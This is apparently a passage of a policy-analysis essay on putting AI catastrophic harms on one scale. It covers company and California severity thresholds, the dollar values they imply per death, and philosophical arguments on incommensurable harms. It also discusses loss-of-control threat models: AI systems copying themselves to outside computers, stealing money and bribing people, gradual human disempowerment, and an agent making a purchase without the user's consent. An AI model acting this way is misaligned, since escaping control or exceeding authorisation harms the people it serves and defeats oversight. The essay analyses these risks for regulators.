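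For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues count casualties, because converting them to dollars would add "a contestable conversion parameter". They compare casualties with the other part of the California definition, which covers harm to more than 50 people. They say that anyone who wants dollars can still convert casualties using the value of a statistical life, which makes expected harm a common measure across both domains. This measure works only for readers who accept the conversion.

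"Casualties" also needs a definition. Anterola and colleagues describe the California threshold in one place as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and in another as more than 50 deaths. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the first definition but not the second. So far the choice does not affect their results, because they give no casualty estimate. They found no basis for estimating how many sophisticated biological attacks to expect, or how many people each would harm, because such attacks have been so rare.

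The third domain is AI systems that do AI research, where the unit is the speed of AI progress rather than a harm. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold at which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests of AI ability into one score. By their calculation, Mythos Preview came to about 2.7 times the trend.

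They chose speed because they saw no feasible way to model how automated research leads to harm, although they expect faster progress to make misuse and loss of control more likely. The threshold makes sense as an early warning, but a fivefold speed-up doesn't correspond to any number of deaths or dollars, so nobody can say whether it is stricter or looser than a threshold set at $1 billion a year.

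### How companies define severe harm

Company safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes these thresholds as levels of capability that would pose severe risk without new safeguards. A company can test a model against such a threshold without a unit of harm, but whoever wrote the threshold had to judge which harms were bad enough to count.

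OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document on legal compliance, published in May, that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the implied exchange rate is $100 million per death. The upper ends, 9,000 people and $900 billion, give the same rate. Pairing the low end of one range with the high end of the other gives $22 million or $450 million. The $100 million rate is about seven times the US value of a statistical life and 1,000 times the rate at the catastrophic level of the 2026 expert survey.

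At a rate this high, financial losses must be very large to count as much as deaths. At $14.2 million per death, 2,000 deaths equal about $28 billion, yet a $150 billion loss with no casualties would fall short of OpenAI's definition. If a grave injury counts as a tenth of a death, as on European railways, 2,000 grave injuries equal 200 deaths, and the rate rises to $1 billion per death. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold to give the worst risks enough attention, and that its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. It probably didn't intend to put a price on a life, but anyone who uses the definition to compare risks adopts the rate it implies.

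| Source | People harmed | Money | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
| California's SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), severe harm | No figure | No figure | – |
| Anthropic, biological and chemical thresholds | No figure, but one refers to Covid-19 | No figure | – |

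California's rate is much closer to the official US value. OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times higher than California's for the number of people harmed and at least 200 times higher for financial damage.

An event can count as severe under one half of OpenAI's definition but not the other. In a July 2026 report listed on the *Threat Modeling* page of GovAI, an AI policy research institute, Matthew van der Merwe considers a cyberattack that leaves about 100 million Americans without power for a week, far more disruption than any such attack has caused. At the cost per person-day of the 2003 blackout, updated to 2025 prices, the loss would be roughly $90 billion to $180 billion, which is below $200 billion. At the death rate estimated for New York in 2003, about 1,100 people would die if the whole week were only as deadly as that blackout, and nearly 8,000 if each day were. The attack could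 then count as severe because of the deaths, even though the economic damage fell short. A long outage probably costs more per day than a short one, so the damage might reach $200 billion too.

Google uses the word "severe" without a number. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, the thresholds for cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons all refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale". A lower tier covers "significant" harm, and the glossary doesn't define either term by deaths or dollars. The shared wording suggests that severe manipulation is about as bad as a severe biological attack. But the framework doesn't show how many changed votes would be as bad as a given number of deaths, so staff reviewing two models could weigh these harms differently each time without noticing.

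An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explains part of the reason. It treats the permanent destruction of humanity as clearly severe, and harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, as not severe. It leaves society to decide which harms in between are severe, according to its tolerance for risk and its idea of harm.

There is a good case for leaving this question to society, because a company has no mandate to decide how many deaths equal a stolen election. But society hasn't given Google a number, and Google still has to decide whether each model's risk is acceptable. Until a legislature or regulator sets a number, the company answers the question case by case, out of public view. The rule about regular harms also has an odd result for cybercrime, which costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year through crimes that happen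 every day. Under that rule, most of the $67.9 billion in Anterola and colleagues' estimate might not count as severe harm.

Anthropic's framework, in the April 2026 version that Anterola and colleagues quote, has no cyber threshold. Its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to damage far beyond past catastrophes such as Covid-19. Unlike a single number, a comparison with the pandemic covers deaths, long illness and lost output together, so nobody has to value them separately. The comparison works badly for harms that look nothing like a pandemic, such as a stolen election, because it is unclear how to rank them against Covid-19.

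### Formal models with one loss function

Some theorists assume a common metric from the start. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors a deployed AI and adjusts the data, hardware or models it uses when its estimated risk grows too high. They define risk as

R = sum over all outcomes ω of L(ω) × p(ω)

where p(ω) is the probability of an outcome and L(ω), the loss function, is a single number for how much harm it does. This is expected harm, and every exchange rate is inside L. If one outcome is a death and another is a $50 million theft, L has to say which is worse and by how much.

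Banerjee and Raju mention several factors to consider, including the type of harm, how many people it affects and how fast it spreads, but their definition has no rule for weighing them. They also note that the monitoring system never observes L directly. They divide the total risk budget among datasets, hardware and models. All three parts are in units of L, so the budget can't be set until someone decides how to compare different kinds of harm.

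They also prove that, under stated assumptions, the system can keep risk within its budget. This guarantee covers only the harms included in the loss function, L. Their definition allows an L that is zero for a rigged election, in which case an AI system could help rig one and stay within budget.

### What separate units lose

Giving each domain its own unit has some merit because it avoids hiding such choices. It also prevents an error in the monetary value assigned to a death from affecting a cyber estimate that includes no deaths. Ziosi and colleagues note that one AI risk may consist of many interacting scenarios, and they warn against adopting a simplified score too early.

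The unit chosen for a domain can still leave out much of the harm within it. Suppose a biological attack kills 40 people and closes a city for a month, at a cost of $20 billion. Its casualty count is below California's figure of 50. The attack might not meet the law's monetary threshold either, because that threshold covers property damage and most of the cost would be lost business. Harms outside the modelled domains, such as lost jobs, would have no estimate at all, even if a developer estimated cyber damage and biological casualties perfectly.

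Separate units also don't help a developer choose between domains. Suppose it can fund only one of two safeguards. One would prevent $1 billion a year in expected cybercrime losses, and the other would prevent 20 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. The biological safeguard is worth more if each death is valued above $50 million. At the US value of a statistical life, preventing the deaths is worth $284 million a year, so the cyber safeguard comes first. At the $100 million per death implied by OpenAI's definition, it is worth $2 billion a year, so the biological safeguard comes first.

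## Can loss of human control be placed on the same scale as deaths and dollars?

Deaths, years of life lost and dollars are all amounts of damage, while loss of control is a state that may hurt nobody at first. Suppose two AI systems each copy themselves to outside computers and steal $3 billion. Engineers shut one down within a week, but nobody finds a way to shut down the other. The two incidents cost the same on the day of the theft, but the second also leaves people unable to stop whatever the system does next.

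Official definitions differ on whether the loss of control has to last. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report also requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, describe a case that only the European definition might cover. A user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, but it made a purchase without the user's consent. A literal reading of the European definition would include that purchase, though Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters intended this.

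### Counting only the damage that follows

The simplest approach is to count only the deaths and losses that loss of control leads to, without scoring loss of control itself. This needs no new unit and avoids double counting, just as analysts can treat a blackout as a cause and add up only its consequences. Supporters can argue that a system nobody controls shouldn't count against a limit on harm if it never harms anyone.

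Loss of control is hard to score because most of the damage may come much later. If analysts count only the first 12 months, the two thefts above would get nearly the same score as long as the second system stayed inactive for a year. If they set no time limit, they have to forecast everything the system might do. Suppose they give a 90% chance of $1 billion in damage, a 9% chance of $1 trillion and a 1% chance that everyone dies. At the OECD's world average of $2.7 million per death, the expected harm is about $216 trillion. The 1% chance of extinction accounts for more than 99.9% of that, so halving that one guess would nearly halve the total.

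A count of damage also records no harm to people who are safe and well fed but can no longer change how an AI system governs them. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether self-government matters apart from its effects.

### Equating it with extinction

Some writers put permanent loss of control in the same category as extinction. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as threats that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses similar wording. Neither definition requires anyone to die. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes a slow scenario from Bostrom's list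 in which evolution erodes humanity's potential or even its core values.

Two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad. Suppose extinction destroys both present lives and humanity's future potential, while a peaceful loss of control destroys only the potential. If the potential is worth 1,000 times as much as the present lives, the peaceful outcome is 99.9% as bad as extinction. If the two are worth the same, it is half as bad. The peaceful outcome is therefore about as bad as extinction only for people who give the distant future nearly all the weight. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths, which would make it about an eightieth as bad as the death of everyone alive.

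One argument for giving loss of control the same score as extinction is that it may lead to extinction. Stix and colleagues quote the philosopher Leonard Dung, who considers extinction the most likely form of permanent disempowerment by AI. But a regulator who accepts this can multiply the harm of extinction by its probability after a loss of control, which allows for outcomes in which people survive. Equal scores would give no reason to prefer a loss of control that people survive to extinction. They also can't be used for a loss of control that lasts a month.

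### Apollo Research's three degrees

A graded scale can also cover short and partial losses of control. Stix and colleagues judge each case by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They reviewed 130 works on AI and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price.

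| Degree | Description | Range in dollars | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum damage, impossible to contain | Existential catastrophe, drawn near $550 trillion | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US assessment of national threats, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which would have made the lower boundary ten times smaller. Stix and colleagues found no published dollar figure for existential catastrophe and drew the upper boundary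 only for illustration.

These are some of the prices behind the plot.

| Scenario | How they priced it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks financial systems and uses the money to bribe people to approve its code | Amount stolen | $3 billion |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | A year of extra US medical costs | $6.3 billion |
| AI systems running power grids cause rolling blackouts | Electricity not supplied over three months | $2.3 trillion |
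| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | Cost of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| Shutting down automated industry causes decades of hardship | A fall of 15% in world output | $16.7 trillion |
| Humanity dies out | Average of two estimates | $543.5 trillion |

Officials can use the scheme's terms to distinguish an unwanted purchase from a takeover. But Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line, and the plot can't distinguish a short, devastating attack from a mild harm that lasts for decades. They defend this choice by arguing that harms that are harder to interrupt usually cost more. That is plausible for blackouts and recessions, but using one figure for both axes makes the second redundant.

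The prices also leave out much of the harm's duration. The $16.7 trillion covers only one year's fall in output, although the scenario describes decades of hardship. Stix and colleagues call the figure extremely conservative. At that rate, the loss would reach $334 trillion after 20 years and exceed their price for extinction after 33 years.

That comparison mostly shows how low the dollar value placed on extinction is. The value, $543.5 trillion, is the average of two estimates, $600 trillion based on Posner's $50,000 per life and $487 trillion for the world's total wealth. It comes to about $68,000 for each person alive, a fortieth of the OECD's world average for the value of a life. Stix and colleagues assign the same amount to Dung's scenario of permanent disempowerment, so their scheme in effect treats it as equal to extinction.

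Their finding that most concrete scenarios are bounded is weak evidence of how loss of control would usually turn out, because they dropped 28 scenarios they couldn't price and excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain. They don't describe any of their boundaries as exact, and they suggest that others could measure severity by effects on health or wellbeing.

A fuller scale would grade duration and reversibility separately. An AI system that escapes control for one hour and wipes a country's only land records causes a short loss of control but permanent damage. One that seizes a port for five years and then returns it intact causes a long loss of control but no permanent damage. Chin notes that an earlier classification of AI harms lists reversibility and timeframe as separate dimensions. A regulator would still need a rule for combining the two grades.

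### When control may never return

A simple model combines severity and persistence by multiplication. Suppose an uncontrolled AI system does harm H each year, and at the end of each year people have a chance r of regaining control. The probability that they are still without control falls by the same fraction each year, so the expected total is

H + H(1 − r) + H(1 − r)² + … = H ÷ r

If the system does $10 billion of harm a year and people have a 10% yearly chance of regaining control, the loss of control lasts 10 years on average and costs $100 billion. The table shows how this total grows as that chance falls, and how it changes if a regulator discounts future harm by 3% a year or counts only the first 100 years.

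| Yearly chance of regaining control | Expected harm | Discounted at 3% | First 100 years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | $19 billion | $20 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $79 billion | $100 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $258 billion | $634 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $332 billion | $952 billion |
| 0% | No limit | $343 billion | $1 trillion |

Without discounting or a cap, the total harm grows indefinitely as the chance of regaining control nears zero. If analysts admit even a one-in-a-billion chance that an AI system escapes control forever, its expected harm is infinite, and so is that of every other system with such a chance. A regulator could then no longer use a limit on expected harm to tell a careful developer from a reckless one.

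Discounting keeps the total harm from a permanent loss of control finite, but it does so by giving less weight to later harm. At 3% a year, a permanent loss of control counts as only about four times as bad as one with a 10% yearly chance of recovery, and harm to people a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as the same harm today. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* are also sensitive to the discount rate. Even in a version of its model where the growing extinction risk stays extremely small, a planner with a low discount rate would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove that risk.

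A cap avoids giving suffering less weight the later it occurs, but its length is arbitrary. Jones's spending model has a kind of cap, because its baseline gives no weight to future generations. A more defensible reason for a finite total is that something else may end the harm, such as a natural disaster that destroys the AI system or humanity. If the chance of such an event is 0.1% each year, a loss of control that would otherwise be permanent has an expected cost of $10 trillion in the example, 1,000 times the yearly harm.

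The model also assumes that the harm and the chance of recovery stay constant. If harm grows by 5% a year and the chance of regaining control is 4% each year, expected harm rises every year (1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008), and the total again has no limit. An AI system that gains resources over time could produce this pattern. A regulator therefore needs to know how the harm and the chance of recovery change over time, as well as the harm in the first year.

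### Pricing the ability to change course

Economists can price irreversibility without adding up centuries of harm. They use option value, or quasi-option value, which is the value of being able to choose after learning more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for land that could not be restored after development. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government can clear for farming or keep while scientists learn what it is worth. Only keeping the forest leaves both choices open.

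Suppose a government could hand its power grid to an AI system but could never take it back. From next year on, the handover would gain $100 billion if the system is safe and lose $60 billion if it isn't, with equal probability. Handing over the grid now would also save $5 billion this year. An immediate handover is therefore worth 5 + 50 − 30 = $25 billion on average, so it would pass a conventional cost-benefit test.

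If tests over the next year will reveal whether the system is safe, the government can wait and hand over only a safe one. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = $50 billion. Without the tests, a handover next year would be worth only $20 billion. In the version of the model set out by Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the difference is

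option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the later values of the two choices and E is the average over what might turn out to be true. Here it is 50 − 20 = $30 billion. After subtracting the $5 billion lost by waiting, the government is $25 billion better off than if it hands over the grid now. Fisher shows that option value is never negative and doesn't depend on people disliking risk.

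A regulator could charge this $30 billion as the cost of permanently giving up control. The charge applies even if the system turns out to be safe, because the government would have given up the chance to find out first. The charge falls if the handover can be partly reversed. If the government could take the grid back next year for $10 billion, an immediate handover would be worth 5 + 50 − 5 = $50 billion, the same as waiting, so the charge would be zero.

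But option value depends on learning, so it is zero if a year of tests would reveal nothing, even if the handover is permanent. The calculation also assumes the $60 billion loss, so someone still has to decide what the later harm is worth. And if analysts have already modelled how people would respond to new information, their total includes the value of being able to respond, and adding option value would count it twice. The OECD describes option value as a reminder to decide rationally, not as a separate part of an asset's value.

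Evidence on the size of option value is thin even for the environment. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more for a year was worth over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that, for AI, gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that pausing early to learn is not always best, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and lessons from today's models may lose value as models change. However, waiting for those gains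 leaves people exposed to the earlier dangers. These results concern when to adopt or pause, a choice that a government no longer has once it has lost control.

### Self-government as something people lose

Option value treats control as useful because it lets people avoid later harm. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) separates that idea from another sense of irreversibility, in which something is permanently lost and nothing else is quite like it, such as a species that goes extinct. The loss need not be infinitely bad, but compensation in some other good doesn't replace it.

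Kulveit and colleagues compare people who lose control of their institutions to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. A person might object to living that way even if the food and housing were excellent. Counting the loss of self-government as a separate harm would take that objection into account and give a score to a loss of control even if it never killed anyone.

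The surveys on free elections give a rough price for one part of losing human control, the loss of self-government. For the average Brazilian, a year without elections was as bad as losing 1.68 years' income, or about 1/93 of a statistical life. Someone with 40 years left to live would therefore lose about 0.43 of a statistical life if elections never returned. The median price in urban China was 27% of a year's income for each year without elections, which gives about 0.07 by the same calculation. On these figures, permanent loss of self-government for everyone alive would be 7% to 43% as bad as killing them, before counting future generations.

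That range is best read as an illustration. Respondents imagined other people taking away their elections, and they may find rule by an AI system better or worse. Their answers may also include fear of poverty or persecution under a dictatorship, so an analyst who listed those harms separately would count them twice. People who already live under a dictatorship have less self-government to lose, so a scale that measures change from their present situation would give their loss a low score.

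A measure of self-government would also have to account for consent. People often hand over decisions to pilots, doctors and navigation software, and few of them feel any loss. The measure would have to distinguish between delegation that people can withdraw and dependence that they can't escape. Kulveit and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

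### Losses with no event to score

Severity tables rate events, such as an attack or an outage. Chin therefore treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual version that involves no attack, escape or power-seeking AI system. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. For example, about 60% of US output goes to pay for labour. If AI does that work, governments could come to resemble oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

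People could lose control to AI through steps that each look like an improvement. A company might give purchasing decisions to AI because its competitors have, and a ministry might let AI draft regulations because it works faster. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. During the relative stage, output could rise quickly while almost all new production served the AI systems' own operations, and under a risk limit set in dollars this would count as a gain.

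This outcome is far from certain. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and doesn't estimate a probability, and voters or governments might resist while they still had influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario and points out that all such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues already respond to the hope that people will resist. For instance, they argue that people who lose their jobs and receive state support would become dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

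Regulators could track AI's influence directly instead of waiting for an event. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest measuring AI's role in courts and security forces, and the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. None of these is a unit of harm. If AI's share of corporate decisions rose from 20% to 40%, nobody could say how many deaths that equals. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open where the tipping points are.

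One way to connect such measures to damage is to use the model of recovery. Suppose a dependence on AI causes $10 billion of harm a year, and a country's annual chance of ending it falls from 20% to 10% as experienced staff retire. The expected total harm doubles from $50 billion to $100 billion, although no accident has happened and this year's losses are the same. Estimating that chance would be very hard. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to identify the moment they lose control, especially in advance.

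## Are some harms impossible to compare on one scale?

Better forecasts would make it easier to put a value on a loss of control. But some philosophers think that certain harms don't fit on a common scale, even when everyone knows exactly how large they are. If they are right, there is no correct exchange rate between deaths and stolen votes, so a regulator can't find one by running more surveys.

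Two harms are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, so nobody can say how many times worse one is than the other. They may still have an order. Most people would say that killing 10,000 people is worse than rigging a village council election, without being able to say how much worse. Two harms are incomparable if they can't even be ranked, because neither is worse and they aren't equally bad. Gardbaum, in *Law, incommensurability, and expression*, describes this as broadly the difference between lacking a cardinal ranking, which gives distances, and lacking an ordinal one, which gives only an order. (Many philosophers use "incommensurable" for both.)

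Incommensurable harms can't be measured on one scale, so a regulator can't add them up and test the total against one limit. A developer could still rank them to decide which safeguard comes first, unless they are also incomparable, meaning they can't be ranked.

### A small worsening that settles nothing

The best-known argument that some harms are incomparable is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit both used in the 1980s. When applied to harms, it works by making one of the two harms being compared slightly worse. Suppose an AI-assisted attack kills 200 people, and in a separate incident an AI system secretly removes 300,000 eligible voters from the electoral roll before a national election.

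1. An assessor who knows all the facts judges that neither harm is worse than the other.
2. An attack that kills 201 people is worse than the same attack with 200 deaths.
3. The assessor still doesn't think that the attack with 201 deaths is worse than the loss of votes.
4. If the original attack and the loss of votes were equally bad, anything worse than the attack would also be worse than the loss of votes. The attack with 201 deaths isn't, so the two harms were not equally bad.

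Weights never behave like this. If two bags weigh the same, a coin added to one makes it heavier than the other.

The argument depends on the judgements in steps 1 and 3, and someone who believes that a vote and a death each have a fixed price will reject at least one of those judgements. *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* (Herlitz, 2025) shows what that person has to accept in health care. Unless one type of benefit always outranks another, some number of cured headaches must be exactly as good as saving a life, and curing that many headaches plus a single dollar must be better than saving the life. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt QALYs as a measure of value, because QALYs give every benefit a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

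The argument doesn't show that deaths and votes can never be ranked. The assessor may be sure that the loss of votes is worse than an attack that kills fewer than 50 people but less bad than one that kills more than 2,000. Only the range in between is unsettled, and it corresponds to an exchange rate of 150 to 6,000 lost votes per death. That range is wide, but it still rules out many exchange rates.

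### Four explanations

The assessor may not know enough to tell whether one harm is worse or the two are exactly equal. That is plausible for many AI harms, since nobody knows how a stolen election will change a country over the next 20 years. But the assessor often still hesitates when all the facts are known. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), doubt that asking experts would settle whether hearing is more important than speaking, a comparison that disability weights are supposed to make.

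In a chapter of the same book, John Broome attributes the problem to vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange and colours near the purple end definitely aren't, but there is no exact point where "redder" stops applying. "Worse" could be vague in the same way. An attack would become worse than the loss of votes somewhere between 50 and 2,000 deaths, but there would be no fact about exactly where. Any precise cutoff would rank the two harms. An extra death would still matter, because an attack with 201 deaths is worse than the loss of votes under slightly more of the possible cutoffs than an attack with 200.

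Broome once argued more ambitiously that vagueness leaves no room for true incomparability. The argument relied on what Broome called the collapsing principle, under which Y is definitely better than X if X is definitely not better than Y and it is unsettled whether Y is better than X. The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample, in which Elson prefers to holiday in any large country over any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France may or may not be better than Ireland. The principle would make France definitely better, and therefore definitely large. But the same reasoning about France and China would make France definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle sometimes fails, but thinks it may hold in ordinary cases.

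Ruth Chang argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that two things can be "on a par", a fourth comparative relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Her usual example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, gets slightly less creative at each step, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and she finds it implausible that one small step could make two artists incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. For the attack, the series would start with one death, which is clearly less bad than the loss of 300,000 votes, and add deaths one at a time. Critics have questioned this argument, and it does resemble the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap, where many small steps add up to a change that no single step makes.

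Raz accepted the argument's conclusion. In his example, a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and no relation of value holds between the two. The person can rationally choose either, and must simply pick one.

For someone writing a limit on AI risk, the dispute matters less than it may seem. More research would solve the problem only if the cause is ignorance. On the other three accounts, no exchange rate within the unsettled range is uniquely correct, however much anyone learns. Vagueness is the most convenient of the three for a regulator. Parliaments often set a definite point for a vague boundary, such as adulthood at 18, and a regulator could likewise treat 500 deaths as equivalent to 300,000 votes. On Raz's account, choosing that figure would impose an ordering that doesn't exist, although the regulator might still need one.

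### Different kinds of valuing

Some objections to a common scale apply no matter how close two harms are in severity. Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different things in different ways, and that comparing their overall worth makes sense only where the comparison has some practical point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives her example of someone who can save a dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks a decent person would ask what they owe each of them, rather than which is worth more. Similarly, a government owes its citizens both fair elections and protection from attack, but it isn't obvious that it owes them some combined amount of the two.

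Chang replies that people sometimes do have to make such comparisons. That reply is strong for AI regulation, even by Anderson's own test, because a regulator with money for only one safeguard has a practical reason to compare the harms that two safeguards would prevent. Anderson also says that incommensurability arises where neither good greatly exceeds the other in its own way of being good, so her view allows ranking a million deaths above one stolen council seat.

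Someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month will probably be indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to see companionship and money as exchangeable is part of having such a relationship, but he doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions, such as those of marriage. That may be acceptable for elections, because citizenship is also a convention, and a person who would happily sell their vote has arguably misunderstood it. In Tetlock's experiments, people condemned an administrator for even considering a trade, which suggests that many people think some trades shouldn't be considered.

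But comparing two losses doesn't imply a willingness to trade one for the other. A widow can say that losing her husband was worse than losing her house without being willing to exchange either. A regulator who ranks a rigged election alongside a deadly attack hasn't agreed to allow the rigging in return for fewer attacks. The objection is stronger against a limit on total harm, which does allow that trade. A company that reduced the number of deaths it was expected to cause could then put an election at greater risk and stay within the limit.

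### When the best choice still wrongs someone

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes the obvious question of what to do from the tragic question of whether any available option is free of serious moral wrongdoing. Suppose a government in a pandemic could save 5,000 lives by letting an AI system read everyone's private messages to trace infections. A cost-benefit analysis might favour the system, and using it might be the right decision. The people whose messages it reads could still have a justified complaint, but subtracting the loss of privacy from the lives saved hides that complaint.

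Nussbaum thinks the tragic question is worth facing because it helps people think about how to design a society in which such choices arise less often. In this case, the government could pay for other ways of tracing infections before the next pandemic.

Nussbaum's point doesn't imply that the options are incomparable. As James Griffin points out, a choice can involve an irreplaceable loss even when one option is clearly better. A regulator can therefore accept her point and still use a common metric, provided that the analysis also records who was wronged and the regulator doesn't treat a favourable total as proof that nobody has a complaint.

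### Rights as constraints

A stronger objection is that rights are limits on action, not quantities. Robert Nozick described them in the 1970s as "side constraints", which restrict what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. Suppose a company could prevent five rigged elections by secretly rigging one. Doing so would score better on a metric that counts rigged elections. But if voters have a right to a fair election in Nozick's sense, the company may not rig one, even though fewer elections would be rigged in total.

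Giving rights enormous weight in the sum changes the problem without solving it. If any violation of a right is worse than any financial loss, a relation Griffin calls trumping, then even a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation outweighs every possible loss of money. Rights would dominate all decisions, and the sum would still favour rigging one election to prevent the rigging of five others.

Constraints are also hard to apply to risks. Almost any widely used AI system has some chance of exposing someone's private data, so a constraint that allowed no chance of this would ban nearly all of them. A workable constraint needs a maximum acceptable probability, and whoever sets it has to consider what people would give up if it were lower. But a regulator can set that maximum for privacy violations without saying how many of them equal a death. The objection is therefore stronger against adding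 rights violations to other harms than against using numbers for them.

### Can headaches outweigh a life?

Many people reject the calculation that makes 37,500 weeks of mild diarrhoea as bad as a death, but few reject all such calculations. If a doctor could save either one person from death or a thousand people from being permanently bedridden, most people would probably help the thousand. Philosophers who accept that choice but deny that any number of headaches could outweigh a life call their view limited aggregation.

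Alex Voorhoeve argues in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) that a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is serious enough by comparison. His test is whether a person could permissibly avoid the smaller harm themselves instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Someone may save their own legs instead of a stranger's life, so losing one's legs is relevant to a death. They may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches counts against a death. The decision-maker then adds up only the relevant harms. On this view, if an AI system gave 100 million people slightly worse sleep, that harm would not count in a choice between preventing it and preventing a death.

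The difficulty is that small steps connect headaches to death. Plausibly, one death is less bad than a large number of people losing both legs, which is less bad than a much larger number losing a foot, and so on through fingers and sprains down to headaches. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Voorhoeve's rule blocks this conclusion, but the ranking of two options can then change when a third becomes available. For example, many headaches may outweigh one lost finger when those are the only options, but the headaches stop counting when saving a life is also an option. Andersson and Herlitz describe another way to avoid the conclusion, which doesn't follow if two neighbouring outcomes in the series are incommensurable in their broad sense of the term.

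Risk also makes harms harder to compare, which matters especially for risk limits. Suppose 10 million people can each avoid a headache by taking a 1-in-10-million chance of death. At the US value of a statistical life, avoiding that chance is worth $1.42 to each of them, and many people would pay more than that to avoid a headache. All 10 million might therefore accept the risk, even though one of them would be expected to die. Once we know who will die, however, that death matters more than all 10 million headaches under limited aggregation. People who favour adding up small harms can reply that a rule everyone would accept in advance can't be unfair to the person who dies.

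That reply works only if people accept the risk and share the benefits. Patients who take a painkiller meet both conditions. People who live near the target of an AI-assisted attack usually meet neither, because the model's benefits go largely to its developer and users. A ban on adding up minor benefits to offset deaths therefore makes more sense for AI than for medicines.

### Does every decision imply a price?

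Defenders of common metrics often give the same reply to all these objections. They argue that governments already decide how much to spend on safety, and that each decision implies a price for whatever it protects. In their view, refusing to state the price only hides it, so stating it is more honest.

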